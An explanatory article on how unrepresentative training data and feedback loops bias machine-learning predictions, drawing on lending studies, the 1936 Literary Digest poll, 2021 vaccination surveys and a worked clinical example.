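# How unrepresentative training data produces biased predictions, and how human–AI feedback loops amplify them

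## What are training data, bias and feedback loops?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that derives its rules from examples, called training data, rather than from a programmer. If the training data leave out or overrepresent part of the population the model is later used on, its predictions can be consistently wrong in the same direction for some people. Banks, hospitals, employers and police forces act on such predictions, and their actions determine much of what enters the next set of training data, so a model's errors can affect what it later learns. Statisticians, computer scientists, economists and psychologists have studied parts of this problem, usually under the name "bias", a word with several meanings.

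### Fitting a model to examples

In a standard example from this literature, a lender has records of past loans. Each record contains features, which are facts known when the borrower applied (income, existing debts, the size of the loan), and a label, which is whether the loan was later repaid. Fitting a model, or training it, means finding a rule that predicts the labels from the features.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights start out arbitrary. For each past loan, the program compares the probability with the label and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the borrower repaid, a predicted repayment probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the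 total penalty, while a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. The program then changes the weights in small steps until the total stops falling. Larger models have more complicated rules and far more weights, but most are also trained by reducing a penalty over examples. In a language model's first stage of training, the features are the preceding words of a text and the label is the next word.

Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, fitted models of this kind to 1,344,936 loans that the American online lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2018. Each loan was labelled "Fully Paid" or "Charged Off". About one in five was charged off, meaning that the lender had given up on collecting the debt. Boddupalli kept a fifth of the loans out of the fitting, as is common practice, to test whether a rule also works on unseen loans of the same kind.

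A new applicant has features but no label yet. The model estimates the applicant's probability of repayment, and the lender uses it to make a decision, often by lending only if the probability is above a cut-off. The model is fitted only to past records, so using it for new applicants assumes that the same features go with the same chance of repayment in both groups.

### Random error and bias

Predictions can be wrong because of bias or random error, which call for different remedies. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, uses a definition from a dictionary of statistics. Bias distorts a result systematically, whereas random error may distort it on any one occasion but "balances out on the average". The bias of an estimation method is the difference between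 the average answer it would give over many repetitions and the true value.

Suppose 20% of a lender's applicants would default, and an analyst estimates this figure from a random sample. The estimate will typically miss by about 4 percentage points with 100 people, and by about 0.4 with 10,000. The typical miss is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of people, so 100 times as much data cuts it to a tenth. Now suppose the analyst's files contain only salaried employees, of whom 15% would default. A hundred records give an estimate of roughly 15%, and a million give almost exactly 15%. The extra data removes almost all the random error but leaves the bias of 5 points. It also makes the wrong estimate look more certain, because the usual margin of error measures only random error. The entry *Bias* in an online statistics glossary gives the example of scales that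 read 0.1% too high, and still do after a million weighings.

More records do not remove every kind of random error. A lender cannot fully predict from an application form whether a borrower will lose their job next year, however many other people's forms it has collected. More information about each borrower can reduce this error.

### Three things called bias

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) call bias an "overloaded" word in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. People use it for systematic error, for a model that works less well for one group than for another, and for a model that reproduces a social stereotype or an existing injustice. These can occur together or separately.

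Credit scores in the United States show how predictions can be less accurate for one group without being consistently too high or too low. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million consumers to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. A widely used score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others, as measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen repayer. Fitting a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the gap. About half of the gap came from the credit files themselves, which often covered few loans or few years for these applicants. Blattner and Nelson point out that the gap need not be bias in the statistical sense. A score can be too high for some people and too low for others, with an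 average error of zero, and still rank people much less accurately in one group than in another. Reliable borrowers in the less accurately scored group then have more trouble showing that they are reliable.

A model with no statistical error can still reproduce a stereotype or an injustice. Mitchell and colleagues imagine data that measure crime perfectly, which would be free of statistical bias but would still reflect the social conditions behind crime and the choices a society made in defining it. In lending, if employers have long kept a group out of well-paid work, its members may default more often, and an accurate model will predict this and make their loans more expensive. An image generator that draws nurses as women may match the employment figures and still repeat a stereotype. Some researchers want the word "bias" to refer mainly to this kind of problem. *Statistical and Structural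 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, uses "gender bias" for the way an algorithm, such as the one the Austrian employment service adopted, amplifies existing discrimination.

Their concern is legitimate, but using one word for all three problems hides that they need different remedies. Better sampling can remove a systematic error, but it cannot add information to a sparse credit file or correct an injustice that the data records accurately. It is safest to use "bias" only for systematic error, and to name a stereotype or a gap between groups explicitly.

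### Calibration

A common check for systematic error in probabilities is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for improving calibration, gives the example that when a calibrated model assigns cases a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them should turn out positive. If a lender's model gives 100 applicants a 0.8 chance of repaying and 65 of them repay, its predictions at that level are too high.

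A model can pass this test overall but fail it for each group. Suppose the 100 applicants are 50 men and 50 women, and 38 of the men and 42 of the women repay. The total is 80, as predicted, but 84% of the women repaid and only 76% of the men. The model therefore overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to men.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found this pattern in practice. They examined 79,251 personal loans made by an American online platform in 2019. The platform's model used neither race nor gender, as the law requires. If the platform had priced risk correctly, loans to every group should have been about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The researchers traced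 the differences in part to predictions that overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The second error favoured Black borrowers, which many readers would not expect. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers ran the calibration test on a model they had built from the same features. The profit figures do not depend on the rebuilt model and are consistent with its results. The platform had also inferred race and gender statistically, partly from names.

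A model can be well calibrated in every group and still catch a larger share of defaulters in one group than in another. In the LendingClub data, Boddupalli found almost the same calibration curve for each income bracket, but the model flagged 72.84% of the defaulters who earned under $50,000 and only 55.98% of those who earned over $100,000. Such a gap can arise even when a model predicts every borrower's risk exactly. In a simple example, two groups each have 1,000 borrowers, everyone's true risk of default is either 10% or 50%, and the model flags the 50% cases. If the first group has 500 people at each level, 300 will default and the model will have flagged 250 of them, or 83%. If the second group has 900 people at 10% and 100 at 50%, 140 will default and the model will have flagged 50, or 36%. A difference in the share of defaulters caught does not by itself prove systematic error, though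 it can matter a great deal to a lender or a regulator.

### Representative of whom, and for what

Like calibration, representativeness is always relative to some set of people. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word "representative" through more than a century of use and found that it could mean typical, proportional, or inclusive. They conclude that it "can rarely stand alone". Its meaning is definite only when given a purpose and a target population, which is the people or cases on which the model will be used.

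The LendingClub records, for example, are a nearly complete account of how the company's borrowers repaid in those years. But a lender who wants to score everyone who applies has a different target population. The records leave out the applicants LendingClub refused, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The records might mislead in other ways if used for mortgages, and Boddupalli does not claim that the findings carry over. The problem in such cases is a mismatch between the data and their use. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin-cancer detection, makes the general point in strong terms, arguing that even a perfect sample of one population gives no information about how a model will perform in another.

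Training data can also be unrepresentative because the population has changed since the data was collected. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s offered African Americans two-thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium, and defended this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Campaigners objected that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent the future. Their objection would have had force even if the census had counted every death correctly.

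Whether a sample is representative depends on its purpose, even when the target population stays the same. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, contrast a sample that is a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, with a sample that covers the population, with enough cases from every group. Suppose that 2% of a lender's applicants are under 21. A miniature of 5,000 people contains 100 of them. This sample is fine for estimating the overall default rate, but if a fifth of the young applicants default, an estimate for them alone will typically miss by 4 percentage points. A sample that includes 1,000 of them reduces the error to about 1.3 points, but it will distort the estimate of the overall rate unless the analyst corrects for the extra young people.

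### Feedback loops

Lenders refit their models as new records arrive, and the old model has often affected those records. A feedback loop is an arrangement in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from the mathematics of dynamical systems and distinguishes feedback from refitting alone. Refitting does not create a loop if the same new records would have arrived whatever the model had decided, because its outputs then have no influence on what it learns next.

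Decisions based on a model's outputs can shape the data used to train later models. Applicants refused by a lender never produce a repayment record, so the next model learns only from people the previous one approved. Pagan and colleagues describe similar cases in hiring, where an employer sees how people perform only if it hired them, and in policing, where officers record crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

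A model's outputs can also become training data. People publish text, images and code that models have generated, and developers gather training data from the same websites. The next model then learns partly from the output of earlier models, even if nobody used those outputs to decide anything.

Predictions can also affect later training data by influencing the people who see them. A recommender system that keeps showing someone one kind of news article may shift that person's opinions, as Pagan and colleagues note, and a loan officer who consults risk scores every day may begin to judge applicants in line with the scores. What these people later click, write or decide can become training data.

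A feature used to train a model can reflect an earlier judgement. When Boddupalli removed income from the LendingClub model, the gap in the share of defaulters caught fell from 16.86 percentage points to 7.49. Removing the interest rate as well reduced it to 3.55. The lender had set that rate at the start of the loan based on its own assessment of risk, and among borrowers who later defaulted, those with high incomes had received slightly lower rates. The new model was therefore partly learning the lender's earlier assessment. If its predictions were used to set the next borrowers' rates, and those rates were used to train later models, this would create a feedback loop.

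Engineers call a loop positive when it amplifies a disturbance and negative when it dampens one, whether or not the result is welcome. Pagan and colleagues found both kinds in simulations of a recommender system, although many discussions of AI assume that loops amplify. In one simulation, two groups of users began with average interest in an item of 0.7 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recommendations pulled each user's interest towards what the system showed, and the groups moved further apart. A loop can also keep a disadvantage in place. Blattner and Nelson describe how people who cannot get credit build up no credit history, which leaves their future credit scores uninformative.

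In another simulation, the loop removed the bias. The system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, and after 50,000 rounds the underestimate had almost disappeared. This correction depended on the designers' assumption that every round added accurate information about what users liked.

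## How does a training set come to misrepresent a population?

People's data reaches a training set in several steps. Someone chooses a source, some of the people in it respond, and some of their records are still available when developers fit the model. At each step, some people are more likely to get through than others. Selection bias arises if their chance of getting through is related to the outcome or to the pattern the model should learn. In *Selection Bias and Self-selection*, the economist James Heckman (1990) traces this bias to any sampling rule other than simple random sampling, which gives everyone the same chance of being included.

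### The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, mailed about 10 million postcard ballots asking people how they would vote in the presidential election. Of the nearly 2.4 million returned, 54% were for the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, and 41% for President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. The magazine had taken most of its addresses from telephone directories and car registration lists. The usual textbook explanation for the error is that people with telephones and cars during the Depression were better off than average and therefore more likely to vote Republican.

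Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this explanation with a Gallup poll from May 1937, which had asked people how they voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. After the poll was adjusted to match the election result, 53.9% of those who owned a car or a telephone had voted for Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 62.5% of the two-party vote. His share was about 56.6% among everyone on the mailing list and 42.9% among those who returned the ballot. On these figures, the list accounts for 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error and non-response for the other 13.7. About a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their ballots, but only a fifth of Roosevelt's did.

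The division is rough. Only 764 people in the Gallup sample said they had received a ballot, and 64% of them claimed to have returned it, when the true rate was 24%. The political scientist Peverill Squire had earlier used the same poll to attribute 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. But the magazine's returns also point to non-response. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown it had sent ballots to at least a third of registered voters, and it reported the same result there as in the country as a whole. In Chicago only about one in five had replied.

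### Other routes

Some people cannot enter the data because the source does not contain them. In 2021 the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey drew its sample from households for which the bureau had an email address or a mobile number. These households made up about 81% of the bureau's address list, according to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021). The remaining 19% could not be selected.

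Collecting whatever data is easiest to get has a milder effect, leaving the training set with few examples of some cases. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) gives the example of a model that uses the features of a place to predict whether an animal species lives there. Field workers gather more records in regions that are easy to reach, so the model has little data from other regions.

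Survivorship occurs when cases drop out before anyone looks at the data. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa have worked less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using the product, as Pagan and colleagues suggest they might, the company keeps receiving recordings mainly from the people it already serves well. A lender has a related problem, known as selective labels, when it sees repayment only for the applicants it approved.

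Analysts sometimes distort a sample on purpose. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about five frauds, too few to learn from. An analyst may therefore keep every fraudulent transaction and only a fraction of the legitimate ones. Medical researchers do much the same in case-control studies, recruiting patients with a rare disease and a similar number of people without it. About half of the sample is ill, so a model fitted to it will greatly overstate an ordinary person's risk of the disease unless someone corrects for the sampling.

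Finally, a population can change after the data are collected. American life insurers were still using mortality figures from 1870 in the 1880s. The link between people's opinions and their willingness to respond can change too. Chance, Kerr and Palmer's *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* compares the magazine's polls with the results in each state. On average, the polls overstated the Republican share by 4.9 points in 1924, 7.3 in 1928, 0.3 in 1932 and 17.4 in 1936. The Republicans won in 1924 and 1928, so the polls still picked the right winner despite overstating their share. The magazine took its record as proof of its method, and even a careful check of the 1932 poll would have found almost nothing wrong.

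### Selection on features and selection on the outcome

What can be done about a skewed sample depends mainly on what determined entry. Let *S* be 1 for a case that entered the data and 0 for one that did not, let *X* be the recorded features, and let *Y* be the outcome. A lender wants to know P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of default among all applicants with given features. Its data show only P(*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1), the same probability among those who entered. Bayes' rule connects them:

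P(*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1) = P(*Y* | *X*) × P(*S* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) / P(*S* = 1 | *X*)

The last two terms compare the chance of entry for people with a particular outcome to the average chance for everyone with the same features. If defaulters and repayers with the same features are equally likely to enter, the two chances cancel out. The data then give the right probability for each kind of applicant, even if they contain far too many of one kind.

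Suppose 10% of 1,000 salaried applicants would default, and 30% of 1,000 self-employed applicants would, so the true overall rate is 20%. If the data contain 80% of the salaried applicants and 20% of the self-employed, they show 80 defaults among 800 people and 60 among 200. The rate for each group is still correct, but the overall rate comes out at 14%. The lender can correct it by weighting each group by its true share of applicants.

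Suppose everyone entered the data, but the lender later lost half of the defaulters' files. The remaining files show 50 defaults among 950 salaried applicants, or 5.3%, and 150 among 850 self-employed ones, or 17.6%. Both rates are far too low, but the lender couldn't tell that from the files alone. If it knew that half the defaulters were missing, it could count each remaining defaulter twice. Without that knowledge, it couldn't correct the rates by reweighting by employment type.

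Zadrozny brought this distinction into machine learning. When selection depends only on recorded features, an analyst can in principle correct for it, provided that every kind of case has some chance of entering the training set. Some methods barely need the correction. In one experiment, Zadrozny made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter a training set of census-type records. As the training set grew, logistic regression did almost as well as it did with random samples, but the error rate of naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another within each outcome, went up. When selection depends only on the outcome, as in the fraud example, an analyst who knows how common the outcome is in the population can also correct for it. When selection depends on both features and outcome, the analyst cannot recover the true relationship from the data alone.

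Economists had met this last problem earlier, because they often see an outcome only for people who made a particular choice. For instance, they know the wages of women who have jobs, but not what other women would earn. If women who would earn less are less likely to take a job, the observed wages overstate what the others would earn. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) showed that the resulting bias is like the bias from omitting a relevant variable from a regression. An analyst who can estimate each person's chance of entering the sample can calculate the missing variable and add it to the regression. This method requires assumptions about how the unrecorded causes of entry and of the outcome vary together, which the analyst cannot fully test with the selected sample.

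The kind of selection an analyst faces depends partly on what the data record. Doctors do not assign treatments at random, so patients who received a drug are a selected group. Zadrozny points out that if a model of side effects includes everything the doctors considered, the selection depends only on the model's features. The *Digest* could not have solved its problem this way. Lusinchi found that in every occupational group, Landon's supporters were more likely to return their ballots, though some groups were too small for the difference to be reliable. Weighting each occupation correctly would have left much of the error in place.

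### How much a small selection effect matters

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that selection causes in an average:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The error is the sample average minus the population average. *f* is the share of the population in the data, so the middle term shrinks to zero as the data approach a full census. *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, a measure of how much people differ. If everyone had the same outcome, a sample of one person would have no error. For a yes-or-no question, *σ* is at most 0.5.

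Meng's data defect correlation, *ρ*, is the correlation between *S* and *Y* across the whole population. It is positive if people with high values of *Y* are more likely to enter the sample, negative if they are less likely to, and close to zero if the sample is random.

The formula follows almost directly from the definition of an average. The error equals the covariance of *S* and *Y* divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *S* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing this standard deviation by *f* gives the formula's middle term.

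In a country of 250 million adults, half of whom would answer yes to some question, a survey with 250,000 responses has *f* = 0.001 and *σ* = 0.5. Suppose *ρ* is 0.005, which most researchers would regard as practically no correlation. The middle term is √999, or about 31.6, so the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. The survey's estimate is therefore 57.9% instead of 50%, with a conventional margin of error of only 0.2 points. A response rate of about 116 per 100,000 among people who would answer yes, and 84 per 100,000 among the others, is enough to produce this error.

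A simple random sample of 40 people would typically miss by the same 7.9 points, so the survey's effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be as informative, is about 40. In general, the effective sample size is roughly *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*², so for a given *ρ* it depends on *f*, the share of the population covered. With the same *ρ*, 250,000 responses from a city of 500,000 would be as informative as about 40,000 random ones. In a random sample from the whole country, *ρ* would typically be around 0.00006, and this near-absence of correlation makes small random samples so accurate.

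A *ρ* of 0.005 is realistic. Meng compared a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election with the result and found a value of about −0.005 for stated support for Donald Trump, meaning that his supporters were very slightly less likely to be recorded as supporting him. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

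Meng could calculate *ρ* only because the election had taken place. Everyone in a sample has *S* = 1, so calculating how *S* is related to their answers requires an outside figure. The formula also assumes that those answers are true. It concerns averages, but it is relevant to a model's predictions for individuals because a predicted probability is in effect an average over similar cases, and the formula holds within any group of cases.

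### The American vaccination surveys of 2021

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination offered a rare chance to apply the formula to very large samples, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses actually given. Bradley and colleagues compared three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

| Survey | Responses | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
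|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post from address lists | 4.2 points |

The two large surveys overestimated vaccination. In April 2021 the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10, meaning its estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A random sample of nine people typically misses by about 17 points on a question that divides the population evenly. The smallest survey's margin of error included the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 waves. The CDC's counts were imperfect, and the analysis allowed for errors of up to 10% in them, but an error of that size would shift the benchmark by less than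 10 points.

Part of the problem was selection on features. People with no education beyond high school, who were less often vaccinated, were 39% of American adults but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after its organisers weighted it by age and gender, because they didn't weight by education. The Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and its sample matched the population on both, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who were vaccinated must have been more likely to respond or to be on the contact list. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and living in the countryside played a part, since neither large survey adjusted for them.

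The organisers of the Facebook survey had advised using it to compare places and times, and treating its absolute figures with caution. But some of these comparisons were also inaccurate. The survey's overestimate was only a few points in January and grew afterwards, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Its ranking of the states had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's in March, though this improved to 0.78 by May.

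The error could have grown even if people did not become choosier about answering surveys. Early in 2021, vaccination depended largely on eligibility. Once it became a matter of choice, it may have been more closely tied to the habits and attitudes that also lead people to fill in questionnaires. The same recruitment method can therefore produce a larger error at one time than at another.

Small size did not guarantee accuracy either, as two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure. Results from other countries are broadly similar. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 points in an online survey with a median of 25,000 responses, and 14 points in a designed survey with 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, which covers 34 German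 surveys, found a median error of 9.8 points. Of these, 24 significantly overestimated vaccination among people aged 18 to 59 and five significantly underestimated it. Most of the early surveys underestimated it, so the direction of the bias varied.

### The text and the raters behind language models

Developers of language models rely on text that is easy to get, so their data is a very large convenience sample. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages. The archive omits pages that require a login, including much of social media, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science (2026)*. Its release 2025-47 was 42.08% English, followed by Russian at 6.48%, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work (2025)*. By comparison, about a fifth of the world's people speak English. Blogs and Wikipedia are among the largest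 sources, and the English Wikipedia has far more articles about sports and music than about physics or chemistry.

Developers then narrow the selection further by filtering this text. To make the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a widely used extract from Common Crawl, they removed pages using blocked domains and lists of offensive words. An estimated 51.3% of C4's content sits on servers in the United States and 3.4% on servers in India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, although a server's location is only a rough guide to where an author lives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models (2026)* reports that the English part of C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, and that most of its documents date from after 2011. A multilingual version covers 101 languages, but many of them have little text, and that text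 is of poorer quality. Repetition also skews training data. In large collections that combine web pages with books, code and academic papers, over half of the documents occur more than once, so some texts count several times in training.

These figures describe public collections. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not disclosed exactly what they trained their models on. How much the skew matters also depends on how a model is used. Mostly American text may suit a tool for American lawyers but be a poor fit for a general assistant in India.

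After this first stage of training, developers commonly adjust a language model using people's judgements of its answers. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) lists annotators' cultural perspectives and selective attention among the sources of unrepresentative data. The annotators are also a sample, made up of people who wanted the work and whom a company accepted, and their preferences stand in for those of everyone who will use the model. If annotators tend to prefer different answers from users in general, *ρ* is not zero, and recruiting more annotators in the same way will not remove the error.

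## How does a model trained on the wrong population go wrong, step by step?

In this invented example, a clinic wants to predict who has a disease from a blood test that comes back positive or negative. Its training data contain 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and half of each group tested positive. In group A, 80% of people who tested positive have the disease, as do 10% of those who tested negative. In group B the figures are 40% and 30%, so the test is much less informative. The records do not show who belongs to which group, so the model can use only the test result.

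### What the model learns

With one yes-or-no feature, a model can make only two predictions. Of the 500 people who tested positive, 380 are ill (360 from group A and 20 from group B). Fitting finds the probability *p* that minimizes the total penalty, −380 ln *p* − 120 ln(1 − *p*). That probability is the observed frequency, 380/500, or 76%. Of the 500 who tested negative, 45 + 15 = 60 are ill, so the model predicts 12%.

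| Group and result | People | Ill | True risk | Prediction | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 450 | 360 | 80% | 76% | −4 |
| A, negative | 450 | 45 | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| B, positive | 50 | 20 | 40% | 76% | +36 |
| B, negative | 50 | 15 | 30% | 12% | −18 |

The fitting worked as intended. Predicting 40% after a positive result would be correct for group B and would cut the penalty on B's 50 records from 48 to 34, but it would raise the penalty on A's 450 records from 227 to 376. Every record counts equally and most come from A, so the prediction with the lowest total penalty is close to A's true risk.

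*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses a general formula to analyse cases like this one. For people with the same features, the best possible model without access to group membership predicts an average of the groups' true risks, weighted by each group's share of those people. With two groups, the error for one is therefore the other's share times the difference between their risks. After a positive result, the error is 0.9 × 40 = 36 points for B and 0.1 × 40 = 4 points for A. Neither error shrinks if the clinic collects data from more patients in the same way.

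Suppose the clinic treats anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which here means everyone who tests positive. Out of 100 people from group A, it treats 10 who are healthy and sends home 5 who are ill, so it makes the right decision for the other 85. Out of 100 from group B, it treats 30 who are healthy and sends home 15 who are ill, so it makes the right decision for 55. It fails to treat 43% of the ill people in group B, compared with 11% in group A.

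Equal numbers would not have solved the problem. With 500 people from each group, the model would predict 60% and 20%, which is wrong for everybody, and the clinic would treat the same patients as before. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls using one model on groups with different patterns "aggregation bias". Such a model may fit the largest group, or it may not fit any group.

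### Why the standard evaluation hides the fault

If the clinic follows common practice, it will test the model on held-out patients from the same source. These patients will have the same nine-to-one mix, so the model will be right for 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 55% = 82% of them. That figure is correct for the clinic's population, but if a hospital then uses the model on a population that is half group B, the model will be right for only 70%.

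A calibration check would not find the fault either, because about 76% of the held-out patients with a predicted risk of 76% are ill. The model even predicts the right total, 440 ill people in every 1,000, although all four predictions in the table are wrong. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) warns of the same problem in studies that replace human participants with language models. In the hospital's population, the errors no longer cancel out. There, 60% of the patients with a predicted risk of 76% would be ill, as would 20% of those with a predicted risk of 12%.

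Counting errors separately for each group would expose the problem, but only if someone had recorded each person's group. Even then, a held-out set of 200 people would include only about 20 from group B, and an accuracy of 55% measured on 20 people is typically off by 11 percentage points. If the source contained nobody from group B, no analysis of the held-out data could show how the model performs on that group.

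Medical statisticians call testing a model on its source population internal validation, and testing it on new patients from another time or place external validation. Internal validation can detect overfitting, where a model has picked up accidents of its training records. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) describe a model for predicting muscle injuries in elite footballers whose area under the curve fell from 0.64 to 0.59 once its developers corrected for overfitting. Sperrin and colleagues think a careful internal validation may be enough if the training data match the target population. Otherwise, the model needs testing on the target population.

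External validation can also mislead if researchers choose the new data because it is easy to get. Sperrin and colleagues discuss T-MACS, a model for diagnosing heart attacks developed in one Manchester hospital and validated in others nearby. Those results would be of limited value to a hospital in London. Without validation data from London, an analyst could weight the results for each patient group by that group's share of London's patients. In the invented example, this gives 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 55% = 70%, which is correct provided that patients from group B are alike in both places.

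Many developers never test their models on data from outside the source of their training data. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had used an independent dataset. In those studies, the area under the curve often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on the independent data. The drop is partly due to differences between patients, and partly to differences in hospitals' laboratory reference ranges, record-keeping and routines.

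### If the result means the same in both groups

Now suppose that a positive result means an 80% risk in both groups, and a negative result means a 10% risk. The mix of groups in the training data no longer matters, because any weighted average of 80% and 80% is 80%. A model fitted to group A alone would make the right predictions for group B.

The model's accuracy could still differ between groups if more of one group tested positive, just as exact risk estimates identified different shares of defaulters in the two groups of borrowers. Pfohl and colleagues therefore warn against treating unequal accuracy as proof of a fault.

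When the same pattern holds in every group, a model trained on one group predicts well for another only if it is flexible enough to represent that pattern. Suppose everyone's risk of some other disease is 5% at age 40, 10% at 50, 20% at 60 and 40% at 70. A straight line fitted to people aged 40 and 50 rises by half a point a year, so it predicts 20% at age 70, half the true figure. A line fitted to older people would be too steep to predict younger people's risk correctly. Reweighting the data towards the target population matters when the model cannot represent the true pattern, as when a straight line has to fit a curve. If the model can represent it, ordinary fitting is enough, given sufficient data. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this result to work by Shimodaira in 2000. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for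 Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems where the model can represent the true pattern, no other method reduces the error at a faster rate than ordinary fitting, even one that uses data from the target population.

The same recorded test result can mean different things in two groups. HbA1c, a common blood test for diabetes, measures how much sugar has attached to haemoglobin over two to three months. G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition common in parts of Africa, shortens the life of red blood cells and so lowers HbA1c without lowering blood sugar. *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance* (Bentley, Ntabadde and colleagues, 2026) compared HbA1c with a slower but more reliable glucose test in 521 African immigrants to the United States. Among those with abnormal glucose tolerance, HbA1c at the usual cut-off detected none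 of the 17 people with G6PD deficiency and 98 of the 195 without it.

The risk after a negative result was about 31% in both groups (17 of 54 people with the deficiency and 97 of 314 without it), although the test appears to mean different things in each. A model that used only "positive" or "negative" would therefore have given both groups roughly the right risk after a negative result. A model that used the exact HbA1c level would be more likely to go wrong, because people with the deficiency had levels 0.9 percentage points lower on average at similar blood sugar.

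### If the model includes the group

Suppose the clinic adds each patient's group to the model, along with its interaction with the test result. The model can now make four predictions instead of two, and on average they will equal the true risks of 80% and 10% in group A and 40% and 30% in group B. This removes the bias, but group B's predictions depend on very few people. Only 50 people in group B tested positive, so the estimate of their risk has a standard error, or typical miss, of √(0.4 × 0.6/50), about 7 points, compared with about 2 points for the 450 in group A. In roughly 6% of samples of this size, more than half of those 50 people would happen to be ill, and the clinic would wrongly treat everyone in group B who tested positive. Unlike the bias, this error shrinks as the clinic recruits more people from group B.

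The clinic would now predict that nobody in group B is ill, and would be right about 65% of them instead of 55%. That is the best possible accuracy with this test, but it misses every sick person in group B, so a clinic might prefer a lower cut-off. Pooling the groups caused 10 points of the original 30-point gap between them. The other 20 points arise because the test is less informative in group B, and no change to the training sample can remove them.

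Including group membership as a feature can also make predictions worse. If the true risk after a positive result were 80% in A and 75% in B, a pooled model would be wrong about B by only 4.5 points, while a separate estimate from 50 people would typically be wrong by 6. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) found in some experiments that having little data on a group harmed predictions for that group more when the model included group membership. The paper also shows that when groups differ only by a constant, everyone's data help to estimate the pattern they share. Only the constant has to be estimated from the group's own data, which adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people from that group in the data.

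In real data, how much it helps to know the group depends on the task. In models that Pfohl and colleagues trained on American census records, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but made little difference to predictions of who earned over $50,000. If the other features reveal the group almost perfectly, as some medical images might, a flexible model can learn a separate pattern for each group without an explicit group feature.

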